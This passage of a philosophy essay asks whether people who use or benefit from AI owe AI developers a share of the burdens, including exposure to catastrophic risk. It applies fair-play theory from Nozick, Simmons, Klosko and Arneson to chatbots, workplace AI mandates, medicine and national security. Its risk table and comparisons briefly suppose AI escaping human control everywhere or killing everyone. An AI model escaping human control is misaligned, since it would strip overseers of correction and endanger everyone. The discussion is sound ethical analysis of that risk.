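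Companies often put AI where people will run into it. Over four months, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet collected 90 screenshots and descriptions of recent AI features for *Imposing AI* (2025), from 53 programs and apps that had previously worked without generative AI. Snapchat kept its AI assistant at the top of the conversation list, and users couldn't remove it. WhatsApp's search bar, which people had used to find contacts and old messages, now also led to Meta's assistant. Photoshop showed users a pop-up about generative AI and, when they closed it, suggested the same feature again. On X, users had to go through five steps to stop the company from training AI on their personal data.

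The sample came largely from apps that the researchers and their acquaintances used, so it can't show how common these designs are, and companies may have changed some of them since. But the examples are a reason to be careful with usage figures, because, as Beignon and colleagues point out, people with no interest in AI may click on such features out of curiosity or by mistake. A man who types his cousin's name into WhatsApp and ends up talking to Meta's assistant has used AI without accepting anything from it.

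Bundling comes closer still to Nozick's example of the books. Bekele reports that Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to the package that includes Word and Excel, so people who subscribe because they need Word now get Copilot as well. Beignon and colleagues suggest that companies promote AI features partly to justify higher prices. A subscriber who never wanted the assistant but pays more because of it is like someone who has a book thrown through her window and is billed for it. The company may be entitled to set its price, since she can stop subscribing, but her payments are not evidence that she has accepted the benefits of AI.

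### Workers who have to use AI

Some people use AI every day because their employer insists on it. According to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026), some employers require staff to use a set number of tokens, the small pieces of text by which companies measure AI use, while others make them log a certain amount of time. More than half of employees have less say than they would like over new technology at work. Stoller reports in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (2026) that the cybersecurity company Mimecast grades its employees on AI, though saving time doesn't count towards the grade.

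The pressure can also be informal. Bekele interviewed Noella Williams, a former social media coordinator who opposes AI because of its environmental impact. Her job involved writing about 15 posts a day. Her employer encouraged her to use ChatGPT without quite requiring it, but she says nobody could have kept up without it. She didn't think the results were much good. Although she used AI a great deal, her use didn't meet Simmons's conditions for acceptance, because she regarded it as forced on her. She could have resigned, but giving up a job is a considerable inconvenience.

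Other workers welcome the tools their employers make them use. Song seems right to think that a person can feel pressured into taking something and still want it. A child whose parents make her go to the cinema may be delighted by the film. Knowing whether a worker would keep using AI if her employer stopped insisting would help show whether she has accepted its help.

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical-device company that carried out something like this experiment. The company required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. Many stopped at around 200, and 31% of the queries were repeated or had nothing to do with work. The company then revised the incentives and lowered the target to 100, in some branches before others, so the researchers could compare them.

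Employees sent 30% fewer queries, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the decline. The number of original, work-related queries hardly changed, and monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%.

These results suggest that the same employee can accept some of what AI offers and put up with the rest. She keeps asking the assistant about a customer's order because the answers help her, but she asked it the same question six times in March only to reach her target. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the company still required 100 queries a month, and employees may have made some of the useful queries to meet that requirement too. But it does show that counting queries could not have measured how much AI help these employees wanted.

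Even the useful answers may be worth less to a worker than they seem. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, describes experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. They trusted 68% of employees who hadn't used AI and 24% of those who had. Some managers have begun to forbid AI-written messages inside their companies. So a worker who uses AI because her company asked her to could lose her manager's trust.

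When she does accept the help, she accepts it to do her job. Her employer chose the AI service, signed the contract and pays for it. If seeking a benefit creates an obligation to those who provide it, her employer is much more likely to have that obligation than she is.

### A patient and a new drug

AI can also benefit people who never use it. Suppose Ruth's retired neighbour has a chest X-ray at a clinic where an AI program checks the images, and the program finds a small tumour that the radiologist missed. She has benefited greatly, but if nobody told her about the program, she accepted medical care from her doctor and received the AI's help without knowing it.

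In medical research, she would normally have known more. Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, explains that study participants learn about the aims, procedure and risks, and can nearly always withdraw. Kane thinks researchers who use AI should state explicitly why they use it, but adds that this is difficult because it is often unclear how the systems reach their conclusions.

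If the clinic does the same and tells the neighbour about the program beforehand, she may be glad of it. She then willingly accepts the care, knowing that it is AI-assisted. If she dislikes the program, she can avoid it only by finding another clinic, perhaps while she is ill, so for her it is an open benefit. She can have the X-ray without accepting the program, just as Willie can walk past the flowerbeds without accepting them.

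The last case is a man with heart disease who takes a new drug. A pharmaceutical company used AI to find the molecule and then spent years testing it. He accepts the drug, since he collects it from the pharmacy every month, but he accepts it as a treatment for his heart. Unless he has read about its history, he no more accepts the benefits of AI than those of the company's accounting software. His relation to the AI developers is like that of the relatives who get expensive presents from a member of a profitable scheme.

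He might know the history and be deeply grateful to the people who built the system. That would be acceptance in a fuller sense, and it would be strange to say that he had no connection with AI just because he has never used a chatbot. But if the system was designed only to predict how molecules behave, accepting its benefits wouldn't make him a participant in the effort to build ever more powerful general systems, the supposed source of most of the catastrophic risk. It would be different if a general model had found the molecule, and as general models do more scientific work, more patients will benefit from them in this way.

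### The willing subscriber

Ruth's case is much clearer than any of these. She looked for a chatbot, chose one and pays $20 a month for it. Suppose no client or agency makes her use it and she could easily cancel. The chatbot is a readily available benefit that she tried to get and got. She also knows roughly what went into it, including the engineers' work and the conversations that other users let the company train on.

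There are good reasons to see Ruth as a customer who has already paid for what she gets. But Song thinks a cooperative scheme needs much less common purpose than Simmons requires. Two tennis players want opposite results, but one who cheats still treats the other unfairly, because she breaks rules her opponent is keeping. If cooperation this loose is enough, perhaps an AI company, its investors and its users form a scheme. Ruth would then be a participant, and like Jones, she would owe the others something even if she had never agreed to it.

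It is less clear that Ruth has accepted the chatbot on the acceptance claim's terms, which include the risk. She plainly wants it for $20 a month. But on the figures used earlier, a 1% chance that AI kills her is a hundred times as bad for her as losing the chatbot. If she had to choose between both the chatbot and the risk or neither, she would choose neither. So Ruth sought out the benefit, like Jones, but like Willie, she would turn it down if it really came with the risk.

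It makes little sense to call a risk a condition of using a chatbot when people face practically the same risk whether or not they use one. A defender might still say that Ruth should give up the chatbot if she won't accept the risk, just as the mother who never takes a turn in the park should keep her children at home. But the mother would avoid the work by staying home, whereas Ruth would face practically the same risk after cancelling.

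Hart's account allows the members of a scheme to make others do their share, but Nozick also argues that having an obligation doesn't always give someone else the right to enforce it. Suppose Jones relents and promises to repair the well, but only after his neighbours have promised never to force him to. He now owes them the repairs, but they may not force him to do them. Developers who expose Ruth to a catastrophic risk impose it on her without asking. They would need to show that she owes it to them to bear the risk, and also that they may impose it on her in this way.

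Subscribing gives Ruth, at most, an obligation to the scheme, and doesn't determine what that obligation requires. Song gives the example of a parent-teacher organisation that expects its members to help but has never specified how much. A parent who takes part owes it some help, but one with a newborn baby may owe it nothing for a while. If Ruth belongs to a scheme for developing AI, we still need a further argument to show whether her fair share is money, training data or exposure to danger.

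## Benefits people cannot do without

Nobody's life depends on the broadcasts in Nozick's neighbourhood, or on a book that a stranger throws through the window. Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, thinks this is largely why Nozick's examples persuade people. It seems wrong to restrict someone's liberty to give her something she could easily do without, even if its value to her outweighs the burden she must bear for it. But Klosko thinks that if the neighbours had protected her from a massacre instead of entertaining her, she would owe them a share of the work, whether or not she had asked for protection.

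If that is right, people could owe a share of the burdens of AI development without having accepted anything. A defender of the acceptance claim could then try to show that nobody can do without AI, instead of arguing about who sought which feature.

### Klosko's conditions

Klosko has no quarrel with Simmons about most excludable goods. People should decide for themselves whether to take such goods and the work that goes with them. Nobody has that choice with a public good. For public goods, Klosko replaces acceptance with three conditions:

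- The good is worth the effort of providing it.
- The good is presumptively beneficial, which means we can presume that everyone needs it for an acceptable life.
- The scheme distributes its benefits and burdens fairly.

Klosko's examples of presumptive goods are physical security, protection from a hostile environment, and the satisfaction of basic bodily needs. Something is not a presumptive good just because people want it. Taylor points out in *Political Obligations and Public Goods* (2021) that we can presume everyone would like a higher income, but people can live acceptably without one.

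The first condition is that the benefits obviously outweigh the burdens for the community as a whole, and so for its typical member. The obligation ends once the burdens come close to the benefits. Since the person never asked to join, the scheme's members must prove that it meets all the conditions.

Klosko's main example is a small territory, X, whose neighbours have announced that they will massacre its inhabitants. The inhabitants organise their defence much as Israel does, with compulsory military service for men and women and yearly reserve duty until a fairly advanced age. One resident would rather not serve. Enough others serve to keep X safe without him, and he can truthfully say that they set up the scheme around him. On Simmons's account, he might owe nothing if he regards the protection as forced on him. Klosko thinks he is obviously a free rider and has an obligation to serve,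 though poor health or a conscientious objection could outweigh it.

The resident's case is hard to dismiss, partly because the enemy has declared its intentions, the danger is death, and the army already works. Klosko also describes a milder case, in which a drought threatens the crop that everyone in a territory lives on. The residents ban car washing and lawn watering so that the irrigation system can save the harvest. Someone who keeps washing his car is still free riding.

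### Adding goods that people could do without

States also build roads and parks, which Klosko calls discretionary goods because people can manage without them. He rejects the idea that enough of these goods together might be indispensable. If it is wrong to make someone pay for one thing he could do without, making him pay for ten seems worse.

Klosko's own solution lets a scheme that already supplies presumptive goods add discretionary ones. Suppose X's defence is worth $5,000 a year to the reluctant resident and costs him $2,000. The government then opens a park, which is worth $50 to him and costs him $100. He loses $50 on the park, but the whole package still leaves him $2,950 ahead. Klosko thinks the resident must pay for the park too, unless he can show that the package has become unfair or costs him more than it is worth. The burden of proof is now on the resident because he already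 has an obligation to the scheme.

On this view, whether the resident owes anything depends on who runs the park. He would owe nothing if a separate club of park lovers had sent him the same bill. Taylor thinks Klosko's attempts to cover more goods either add few obligations or run into new objections. Like Simmons, Taylor would divide the costs of optional public goods in proportion to what each person gains. If the park costs 40 cents for every dollar of benefit, the resident would owe $20 for his $50 of benefit. Taylor argues that this answers Nozick's complaints about unequal benefits without requiring people to accept or need the good.

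### Refusing a kidney and refusing an army

The resident of X might say he doesn't want to be defended. Klosko, in *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits* (2014), asks whether that would release him from any obligation. He begins with Beth, who will die without a kidney transplant. Members of an organ scheme are willing to donate their own organs and get priority for transplants in return. One of them offers Beth a kidney and she refuses. She owes the scheme nothing, however foolish her decision.

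Klosko then supposes that the doctors sedate her and transplant the kidney anyway. Beth has received an enormous benefit, but she still owes nothing, because the doctors could have respected her refusal. This seems to support the resident of X, who has also received a great benefit after turning it down.

In another version, Beth wants the kidney but not the obligation. She knows from inside information that the doctors will operate whatever she says, so she says no. Klosko thinks this time she does owe the scheme her share, because her refusal was insincere and she gave up nothing by refusing.

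A person who refuses a public good loses nothing by refusing, since she gets it anyway. If refusing were enough to cancel the obligation, everyone would have a reason to refuse. So Klosko requires the refusal to be sincere and backed by reasonable arguments. His main check is the alternative test, which considers how the person would manage if refusing the good meant going without it. A man who says he could replace the American armed forces with his own pistol fails the test, but a devout pacifist may pass, because she would rather face the consequences than have others use violence to protect her.

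People can also deceive themselves into believing they don't need a good, because that belief lets them avoid contributing to it. Klosko suspects that this explains much denial of climate change. He doesn't extend the charge to people who accept the science but disagree about what to do, since reasonable people can differ about that.

Renzo (2013), in *Fairness, self-deception and political obligation*, doubts that Klosko can avoid both hypothetical consent and paternalism. If people owe their share because any rational person would want the good, the argument seems to rest on hypothetical consent. If they owe it regardless of what they want, imposing the good on them limits their liberty, which looks paternalistic. Klosko denies that he relies on hypothetical consent, because he holds that the obligation comes from actually receiving the good. But his example of the pacifist shows that what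 a person wants still matters to some extent.

Renzo thinks a person has no obligation if she would refuse the good even without deceiving herself out of a wish to free ride. But officials can't always tell who meets this condition, so he thinks they may sometimes treat people who give no adequate reasons for refusing *as if* they had an obligation. For example, a tax office might be right to bill a sincere anarchist who can't explain his refusal, even though he doesn't owe the money.

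### Fairness or a duty to help

Simmons suspects that Klosko's argument has little to do with fairness and relies instead on the importance of the goods and on "some unacknowledged natural duty to help make them generally available." People have such duties, like the duty to pull a drowning child out of a pond, whether or not they have received anything. John Horton and Leslie Green have made similar objections. If everyone desperately needs protection, perhaps the resident of X should help because his neighbours need it, not because he receives it himself.

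Klosko (2020), in *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice*, answers with an example of three people. Anne lives in a community whose members defend her, Ben lives outside the area they protect, and Carl lives in another country with its own army. None of the three contributes to the defence of Anne's community. If the duty were just to help provide security, the community's members could complain equally about all three, but they plainly have a stronger complaint against Anne. Carl owes his share to the people who defend him.

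Klosko also argues that natural duties are too weak to explain what states demand. A passer-by must rescue a drowning man even if it ruins her shoes, but she need not enter a burning building that may collapse. Military service, however, requires people to risk their lives. Klosko thinks fairness can explain this demand because soldiers receive protection from others who bear similar burdens, though he too limits how dangerous those burdens may be.

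The comparison between Anne and Ben is good evidence that receiving protection matters, but weaker evidence that receiving it is enough, because nothing in the example suggests that Anne doesn't want to be defended.

### Arneson's version

Richard Arneson had revised the principle in another way in 1982. As Taylor explains, he limited it to goods that cannot practically be withheld from anyone, and to people whose benefits outweigh the burden of doing their share. In *Doubting and Defending the Principle of Fairness*, Arneson (2011) justifies the first limit by arguing that a good is a gift if the provider could have negotiated a price beforehand but handed it over without doing so. The man who throws books into houses could have knocked and negotiated first, so his books are gifts. Farmers who guard a valley against bandits can't bargain with each household like this, because their patrols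 would also protect the households that refused.

Garrett Cullity's *Moral Free Riding* (1995) also argues that people can free ride unfairly without having accepted anything. But Cullity doesn't think it matters whether the good is excludable, and gives an example like Tosi's train, where nobody checks that passengers have paid. Arneson replies that the passengers' honesty produces a second good, a low fare, because the railway doesn't have to pay inspectors. Every passenger benefits from it, including those who cheat.

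Another critic, David Estlund, doubts that a person can be a free rider without taking anything. Arneson answers that if robbers made a cash register spring open and the money landed in a bystander's lap, the bystander would do wrong by keeping it. This shows that people can take advantage of others passively. But unlike the bystander, who can give the money back, the resident of X has no way to return his safety.

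Nozick worried that a scheme might take the place of one that a person would prefer. Arneson replies that the existing scheme only has to be good enough, but adds a condition that matters for AI: a scheme that prevents a significantly better one from emerging is harmful and creates no obligation.

In a later talk, *Patching up and tearing apart the Hart-Rawls Principle of Fairness*, Arneson suggests that even intolerably unjust schemes can create obligations among the people who cooperate in them. He also raises the possibility that the principle is only a useful rule for bringing about good consequences. If so, it would give AI developers little help, because they would have to show that running the risk has better consequences than not running it. Critics of the acceptance claim deny that it does.

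### Relying on a scheme

Klosko and Arneson both assume that people owe something only if they end up better off. Koltonski (2016), in *The Principle of Fairness, Political Duties, and the Benefit Proviso Mistake*, disagrees. Suppose a woman takes a bus without paying so that she can bail a friend out of jail with her own money. She would have been better off if she had never reached the police station, but it is still unfair of her not to pay the fare. Koltonski thinks she owes it because the ride helped her do what she had decided to do.

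On this view, people who rely on a cooperative scheme in pursuing their own plans must bear a proportionate share of the cooperators' sacrifices. In one example, a neighbourhood puts on weekly concerts. A man enjoys them on his evening walk, but he would take the same route without the music. A woman who runs a research firm invites job candidates to dinner on concert nights because the music helps her recruit them. Koltonski thinks the woman owes a contribution and the man doesn't. This view explains better than Klosko's why conduct matters when the good is pleasant but inessential.

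People can rely on a scheme without knowing it. A man might reasonably believe that his tap water comes from his own well when his neighbours' work supplies it. Koltonski thinks this man has a duty to help but a good excuse for not helping. Simmons would say he has no duty yet. Koltonski objects that, if Simmons were right, a friend who knew the truth would have a reason to keep it from the man, to spare him the work.

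Koltonski makes an exception for people whom a scheme's members have wrongly left with no alternative to its benefits. The members can't demand a contribution from them. In an example from Simmons, a drought dries up every well in a neighbourhood. One woman wants to dig a deeper well, but her neighbours run a water trench across the only suitable spot on her land and prevent her from moving it. She owes nothing for the water if they could just as easily have dug the trench somewhere else, but she does owe something if that was the only possible route.

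### Chatbots

Klosko's argument would not apply even to an indispensable chatbot, because an account is an excludable good, so whatever Ruth owes for hers depends on her choosing to have it. Arneson's version gives the same result, because a company can ask for payment before it opens an account, and an account it opens for free is a gift.

A blind man might depend on a chatbot to read him his letters, and it could be as important to him as the kidney was to Beth. But like Beth, he could refuse it and would then have to go without, so his refusal would cancel any obligation.

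For most people, chatbots are discretionary. Ruth's brother uses one to plan holidays, and he can easily explain how he would manage without it, because he planned them himself until a few years ago. Without a chatbot, Ruth might lose clients, but she could still translate.

AI might supply other benefits that reach everyone and that nobody can do without. In Klosko's argument, the obligation comes from receiving a good, so it matters whether people already receive these benefits or have only been promised them. It also matters whether the benefits require ever more powerful general systems, since most of the catastrophic risk supposedly comes from building them.

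### Medical advances

Health is as plausible a presumptive good as security. Although a particular drug can be withheld from people, no one can be excluded from the benefit of ending an infectious disease. Eradicating smallpox protected everyone, including people who had refused the vaccine. If AI helped to end malaria, everyone in the affected countries would receive a good they could hardly claim not to need.

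AI has already made some important contributions to medicine. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps researchers understand diseases and design drugs. In 2022 the company and its partners published free predictions for more than 200 million proteins. But AlphaFold is a specialized tool for biologists and works without general abilities. A society could support much research like this without trying to build a system that outperforms people at everything.

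On Klosko's view, people can't owe anything for a good they haven't received. They therefore owe nothing yet for future cures, though defenders of faster development may well be right that general systems are taking on more and more scientific work and that the next cures may depend on them.

His drought example helps the defenders somewhat. The residents must save water in June for a harvest in September, so members of a scheme can evidently ask for contributions before the benefit arrives. But these residents know how much water the crop needs and can expect to eat in the autumn. A better comparison for AI would be residents who want everyone to give up water for an experimental crop that may feed the whole territory or poison the soil. Members of a scheme must prove that its benefits obviously outweigh its burdens, and the residents backing the experimental crop couldn't.

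How much people need AI progress to be fast is also hard to assess. A woman with a fatal illness could survive if a cure arrives in 2030 but die if it arrives in 2035. She has a powerful reason to want quick progress, and others have a reason to help her. But their reason is a duty to help someone in need, as Simmons suspected, and healthy people wouldn't owe it because of any benefits they had received from AI.

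### AI as basic infrastructure

Perhaps AI will become as necessary as electricity. Nobody needed electric power in 1850, but today a hospital without it would have to send its patients away. Banks already use AI to detect fraud, which benefits Ruth's retired neighbour too.

Software security is a better example because it is closer to a public good. In 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest in which AI systems searched open-source software for flaws and repaired them. When someone fixes a flaw in a program that thousands of hospitals and water companies run, everyone who depends on those organizations is a little safer. People already get this benefit, and it is hard to see how a modern city could manage without secure software.

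The contest's systems drew on general language models, so specialised tools may not be enough. But maintaining an existing service is different from developing a more powerful one. An electricity grid needs constant maintenance, not a higher voltage every year. If society came to depend on today's AI models, people might owe their share of the cost of running and repairing them, without owing anything towards developing new ones.

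Security is a partial exception, because if criminals get better models, hospitals will need better models too. But criminals get many of their tools from the same industry. If a developer releases a model that can break into hospitals and then says everyone needs its next model for protection, it is rather like the neighbours who ran the trench over the only place for a well. Koltonski's exception is about people whom a scheme has deprived of a way to provide for themselves, so it doesn't strictly cover this case. Still, if the developer had no good reason to release the first model, it is hard to see how it could justify charging people for protection from it.

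Dependence can also grow because companies remove the alternatives. If every bank in town replaced its staff with AI, the retired neighbour would have to use AI to get at her savings. Whether Koltonski's exception helped her would depend on whether she had a right to deal with a person, and the principle of fairness can't settle that question.

### Protection against a rival's AI

The argument is strongest when applied to national security, because that case comes closest to territory X. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, and that the United States and its allies must build it before China does. If he is right, a country that stopped developing AI could be left defenceless against a rival. Its own AI programme would protect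 all its residents, including those who hate AI. They would need this protection as much as the people of X need an army, so they would owe a fair share of the programme's burdens. The defender counts the risk of an accident among those burdens.

This argument doesn't depend on chatbots being indispensable or on anyone having accepted any benefits. It also explains why the country needs the most powerful systems, since the second-best might be useless in a war.

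Part of the good already exists, since armed forces use AI to analyse intelligence and network defenders use it to find intruders. But while soldiers on the border already make the people of X safer, the protection that would justify a race to superintelligence would come from a system that nobody has built, and would guard against another system that nobody has built.

It is also more doubtful that the programme would make people safer. Suppose, for illustration, that a country faces two equally bad possible disasters over the next decade, at most one of which will happen. A rival might use AI to conquer the country, or AI might escape human control everywhere.

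| What the country does | Conquest | Loss of control | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops developing more powerful AI | 10% | 3% | 13% |
| Races, and the rival keeps its old pace | 4% | 5% | 9% |
| Races, and the rival speeds up | 7% | 8% | 15% |
| Agrees limits that both sides keep | 3% | 1% | 4% |

Racing lowers the total risk by four percentage points if the rival keeps its old pace, but raises it by two points if the rival speeds up. In the second case, the programme hasn't given anyone the security they are supposed to owe something for. An arms race could easily produce that result. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that a state trying to gain a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke its rivals, who might sabotage its projects.

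The figures are invented, and other figures would favour racing more strongly. But Klosko puts the burden of proof on the people who run the scheme, who would have to show that its benefits obviously outweigh its burdens. The people of X could see this without a forecast, because the alternative to an army was a massacre. It will be hard to show for AI while experts disagree so widely about the size of the risks.

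By Arneson's condition, the race would create no obligation if it prevented a workable agreement, which in this example is far safer than racing. Supporters of the race will answer that no such agreement is available because a rival would cheat. Racing would be much harder to defend if inspectors could reliably detect large AI projects. If they could not, the comparison with X would be stronger.

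Someone who prefers an agreement to a race also doesn't have to pass the alternative test, because she isn't refusing security, only disagreeing about how to get it. People who accept climate science but dispute a particular policy are in a similar position. But this kind of disagreement doesn't always excuse someone, since a resident of X who wanted a wall instead of an army would still have to serve.

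But the people of X organised their defence together, while AI companies have made many of the important decisions themselves. Klosko holds that the procedure for choosing which discretionary goods a scheme supplies, and how, must be fair to everyone taking part. It would be odd to require less when the choice of method could be fatal. Arneson is more permissive and thinks anyone may start a cooperative scheme without special authority. The objection would be much weaker if an elected government adopted an AI programme after an open debate. People might then owe the state taxes, perhaps including, by Klosko's reasoning about parks, taxes for AI services they could do without. They still wouldn't owe the companies anything beyond what the state had agreed to pay.

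### Why use would no longer matter

If the security argument succeeds completely, an American AI programme protects Ruth, assuming she lives in the United States, and it protects her retired neighbour equally well. Both then have the same obligation, even though the neighbour has never opened an account. Ruth's obligation would not change if she cancelled her subscription, because the programme would go on protecting her. If the argument fails, neither owes anything for protection, though Ruth still owes the fee for her chatbot subscription.

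The same would be true if Simmons were right that the obligation comes from a natural duty, because people have natural duties whether or not they use chatbots. Koltonski's version leaves more room for conduct to matter, since relying on something is part of a person's conduct. But the neighbour, like Ruth, relies on living in a safe country whenever she plans for next year.

If anything, using AI would count in Ruth's favour. Her $240 a year helps pay for the research that supposedly defends the country, while her neighbour contributes only through taxes. If money were the burden to be shared, the neighbour would look more like the free rider.

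The obligation would depend much more on where people live than on whether they use AI. Klosko limits a scheme's community to the people it benefits directly, so people abroad who benefit incidentally don't owe it a share. A woman in Brazil might pay for the same chatbot as Ruth and use it twice as much. The American programme isn't meant to defend her, but a loss of control would reach her too. In the illustration, racing raises her risk of that from 3% to at least 5%, and she gets none of the protection from conquest. She would owe the programme nothing, while Ruth's neighbour, who has never used AI, might owe it something.

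## Whether exposure to catastrophe can be a fair share of the burden

Even if all the objections so far fail and Ruth does owe something to the people who develop AI, the acceptance claim still needs the premise that bearing a risk of catastrophe is something she could owe. People who benefit from a scheme usually owe it money or work. But soldiers owe service that may kill them, so a fair share can sometimes include danger.

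### Contributions and side effects

Klosko lists physical labour, restraint in consumption and money as examples of what members of a scheme might have to contribute. All of these help to provide the good. A conscript's service does too, since the border is a little weaker if he deserts. He faces danger as part of that service, because nobody can guard a hostile border in complete safety.

Ruth's exposure to an AI disaster isn't part of any service, and it benefits no one. If she moved to another planet, where no such disaster could reach her, engineers on Earth would build the same models at the same speed.

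In one of Klosko's examples, cars have polluted a territory's air so badly that people with certain lung conditions struggle to breathe, and soon everyone will. The residents agree to drive less and to modify their cars. Each resident owes it to the others to help reduce the danger, and breathing the bad air doesn't count as anyone's share. If AI development resembles this scheme, the developer who skips safety work is the one refusing to do his part.

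A defender of the acceptance claim can answer that putting up with a by-product is sometimes a contribution. Imagine a town with an airport that all its residents use. The households under the flight path have a legal right to quiet, and any of them could get a court order closing the runway. None of them does, and their restraint keeps the airport open as much as the air traffic controllers' work does. If one household flew abroad every summer and then sued to stop the planes, the others could fairly complain. This arrangement is close to Hart's mutuality of restrictions.

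On this version, Ruth contributes by not obstructing AI development, and the danger she faces is only what makes her restraint a sacrifice. This is a considerable improvement, because such restraint does help to keep development going. If enough people went to court or voted for a ban, development would slow.

But households that tolerate noise are giving up a right to quiet. A developer who says that Ruth owes it her patience has to admit that she has a right to object in the first place. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) defends a similar right not to be exposed to a risk of relevant harm without sufficient reasons. The right has limits, because people are also entitled to do some things that endanger others slightly, such as driving. Still, the person creating the risk has to supply the reasons.

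The households are also obliged to tolerate only the noise that the flights require. If quieter engines are cheap and an airline refuses to buy them, tolerating the extra noise adds to the airline's profits but doesn't help anyone travel. Much of the risk from AI may also be avoidable at low cost. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts put the chance of dangerous AI capabilities causing a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5% if companies and governments carried on as they were, and at 12% if they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. On those figures, more than two fifths of the risk brings little benefit except savings and speed for developers. The airport argument could oblige Ruth to tolerate at most the remaining risk.

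### How much danger a scheme can demand

Airport noise doesn't kill anyone, so that example can't show that people could owe it to others to tolerate a risk of death. Klosko's military examples come closer to showing this. In any army some soldiers die while others have fairly pleasant duties. Klosko thinks the unlucky ones still had an obligation to serve, provided the assignments were fair and each was made on good grounds. A commander may even have to sacrifice some soldiers for the larger unit, and they must go if the benefit is large enough and the commander has chosen them fairly.

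A scheme can be worthwhile for a community even though it is ruinous for a few members, as when soldiers die so that the rest of the community can live. Extinction would be ruinous for everyone and would leave no community for which the scheme could have been worthwhile.

Klosko also describes cases where the danger is too great for people to be obliged to face it. In Thucydides' history of the Peloponnesian War, the island of Melos faces an Athenian force it can't hope to defeat. Even if the Melians prize freedom above everything else, Klosko thinks an individual citizen has no obligation to join the defence, since it will almost certainly fail and probably get them all killed. He takes the same view of the Alamo, the Texas fort that a Mexican army surrounded in 1836, writing that "hopeless causes require volunteers." The fort's commander, Colonel Travis, let anyone who wished to escape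 try.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone if anybody built it under present conditions. If they are right, AI is a hopeless cause like Melos, and nobody owes the project anything. Most experts think the danger is much smaller, so the comparison with Melos doesn't settle the question for them. But unlike the men at the Alamo, who had permission to leave if they disagreed with their commander, people who disagree with AI developers have nowhere to go to escape the risk.

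Klosko's hardest case concerns medical experiments on unwilling people that would bring enormous benefits, shared equally by everyone. He doubts whether a society should allow the experiments, because the burdens are so severe. He then supposes that a plague threatens to kill a high percentage of the population and that the experiments would probably avert it. In that case, he says, perhaps the society should go ahead and the people it selects would have an obligation to comply. He compares the arrangement to Shirley Jackson's story "The Lottery," in which villagers draw lots and stone the loser to death.

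Many people will think Klosko goes too far here. Steigleder, for example, holds that nobody may sacrifice one person for another, or even for many others. This objection has less force against AI developers, who might risk people's lives but don't intend to kill anyone.

The plague offers the defender a promising comparison. The benefits of the experiments were already enormous before Klosko added the plague, and he changed his answer because of how badly things would go without them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill 170,000 people every day. If advanced AI could probably stop most of those deaths, the defender might argue that we are already in a situation like the plague.

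To judge the comparison, we need some idea of how large the risk is and how many deaths AI would prevent. By Klosko's standard, the benefits must "obviously outweigh" the burdens.

### Weighing the risk against the benefits

Cancelling her subscription would hardly make Ruth any safer, but what matters here is whether AI development as a whole leaves her better off. Suppose it is worth $2,000 a year to her, with $1,000 coming from her chatbot and the rest from cheaper and better services elsewhere. Since she values her life at $10 million, the largest added risk of death that this would make up for is

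$2,000 ÷ $10,000,000 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000 a year.

Ten million dollars is a common round figure, but it is now somewhat low. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as their base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012. At $14.2 million, Ruth would break even at a risk of about 1 in 7,100. Klosko requires more than breaking even, because the benefits must "obviously outweigh" the burdens. If that means the benefits must be at least twice the burdens, the limit at $10 million falls to 1 in 10,000.

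Now suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing Ruth over the next ten years. That is about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is equivalent to losing $10,000 a year, or five times what she gains. At the official value, it is equivalent to losing $14,200 a year.

Some published estimates are much higher than 1%, but they measure different things. In the study of 272 experts, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. A million deaths among 8 billion people is a 1 in 8,000 chance of death for the average person. So a 21.5% chance of a disaster of exactly that size within five years would cost Ruth only about $54 a year. AI is a bad bargain for her because a disaster could be far larger.

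The same study cites a forecasting tournament in which the median expert estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century was about 3%. The tournament's superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, put it at 0.38%. The table spreads both figures evenly over 75 years.

| Estimate | Average person's added risk each year | Yearly cost to Ruth at $10 million |
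|---|---|---|
| 21.5% chance of a million deaths within five years | 1 in 186,000 | $54 |
| 0.38% chance of extinction this century | 1 in 20,000 | $500 |
| 3% chance of extinction this century | 1 in 2,500 | $4,000 |
| 1% chance that AI kills her within ten years | 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 |

If the superforecasters are right, Ruth gains four times as much as she loses, and AI development could pass this part of Klosko's test. If the experts are right, she loses twice as much as she gains. But if all the danger falls within the next 20 years, her yearly loss during that time rises to $1,900 on the superforecasters' estimate, which is almost exactly what she gains, and to $15,000 on the experts' estimate.

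In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most of his scenarios, it is worth spending at least 1% of national output each year to reduce AI risk, even without counting future generations. These results suggest that people are currently bearing much more risk than they need to because too little is spent on reducing it, though the results don't show that AI development should stop.

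### How longer lives change the result

The benefits considered so far have all been financial. If AI also made Ruth less likely to die of cancer or heart disease, she could weigh that directly against the added risk.

Suppose her chance of dying from ordinary causes is 0.3% a year, which is roughly right for a middle-aged American, and AI-assisted medicine halves it. Avoiding that 0.15% annual risk is worth $15,000 to her. With the other $2,000, she gains $17,000. The AI risk costs her $10,000, so her net gain is $7,000.

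In general, the bargain is a good one for her if

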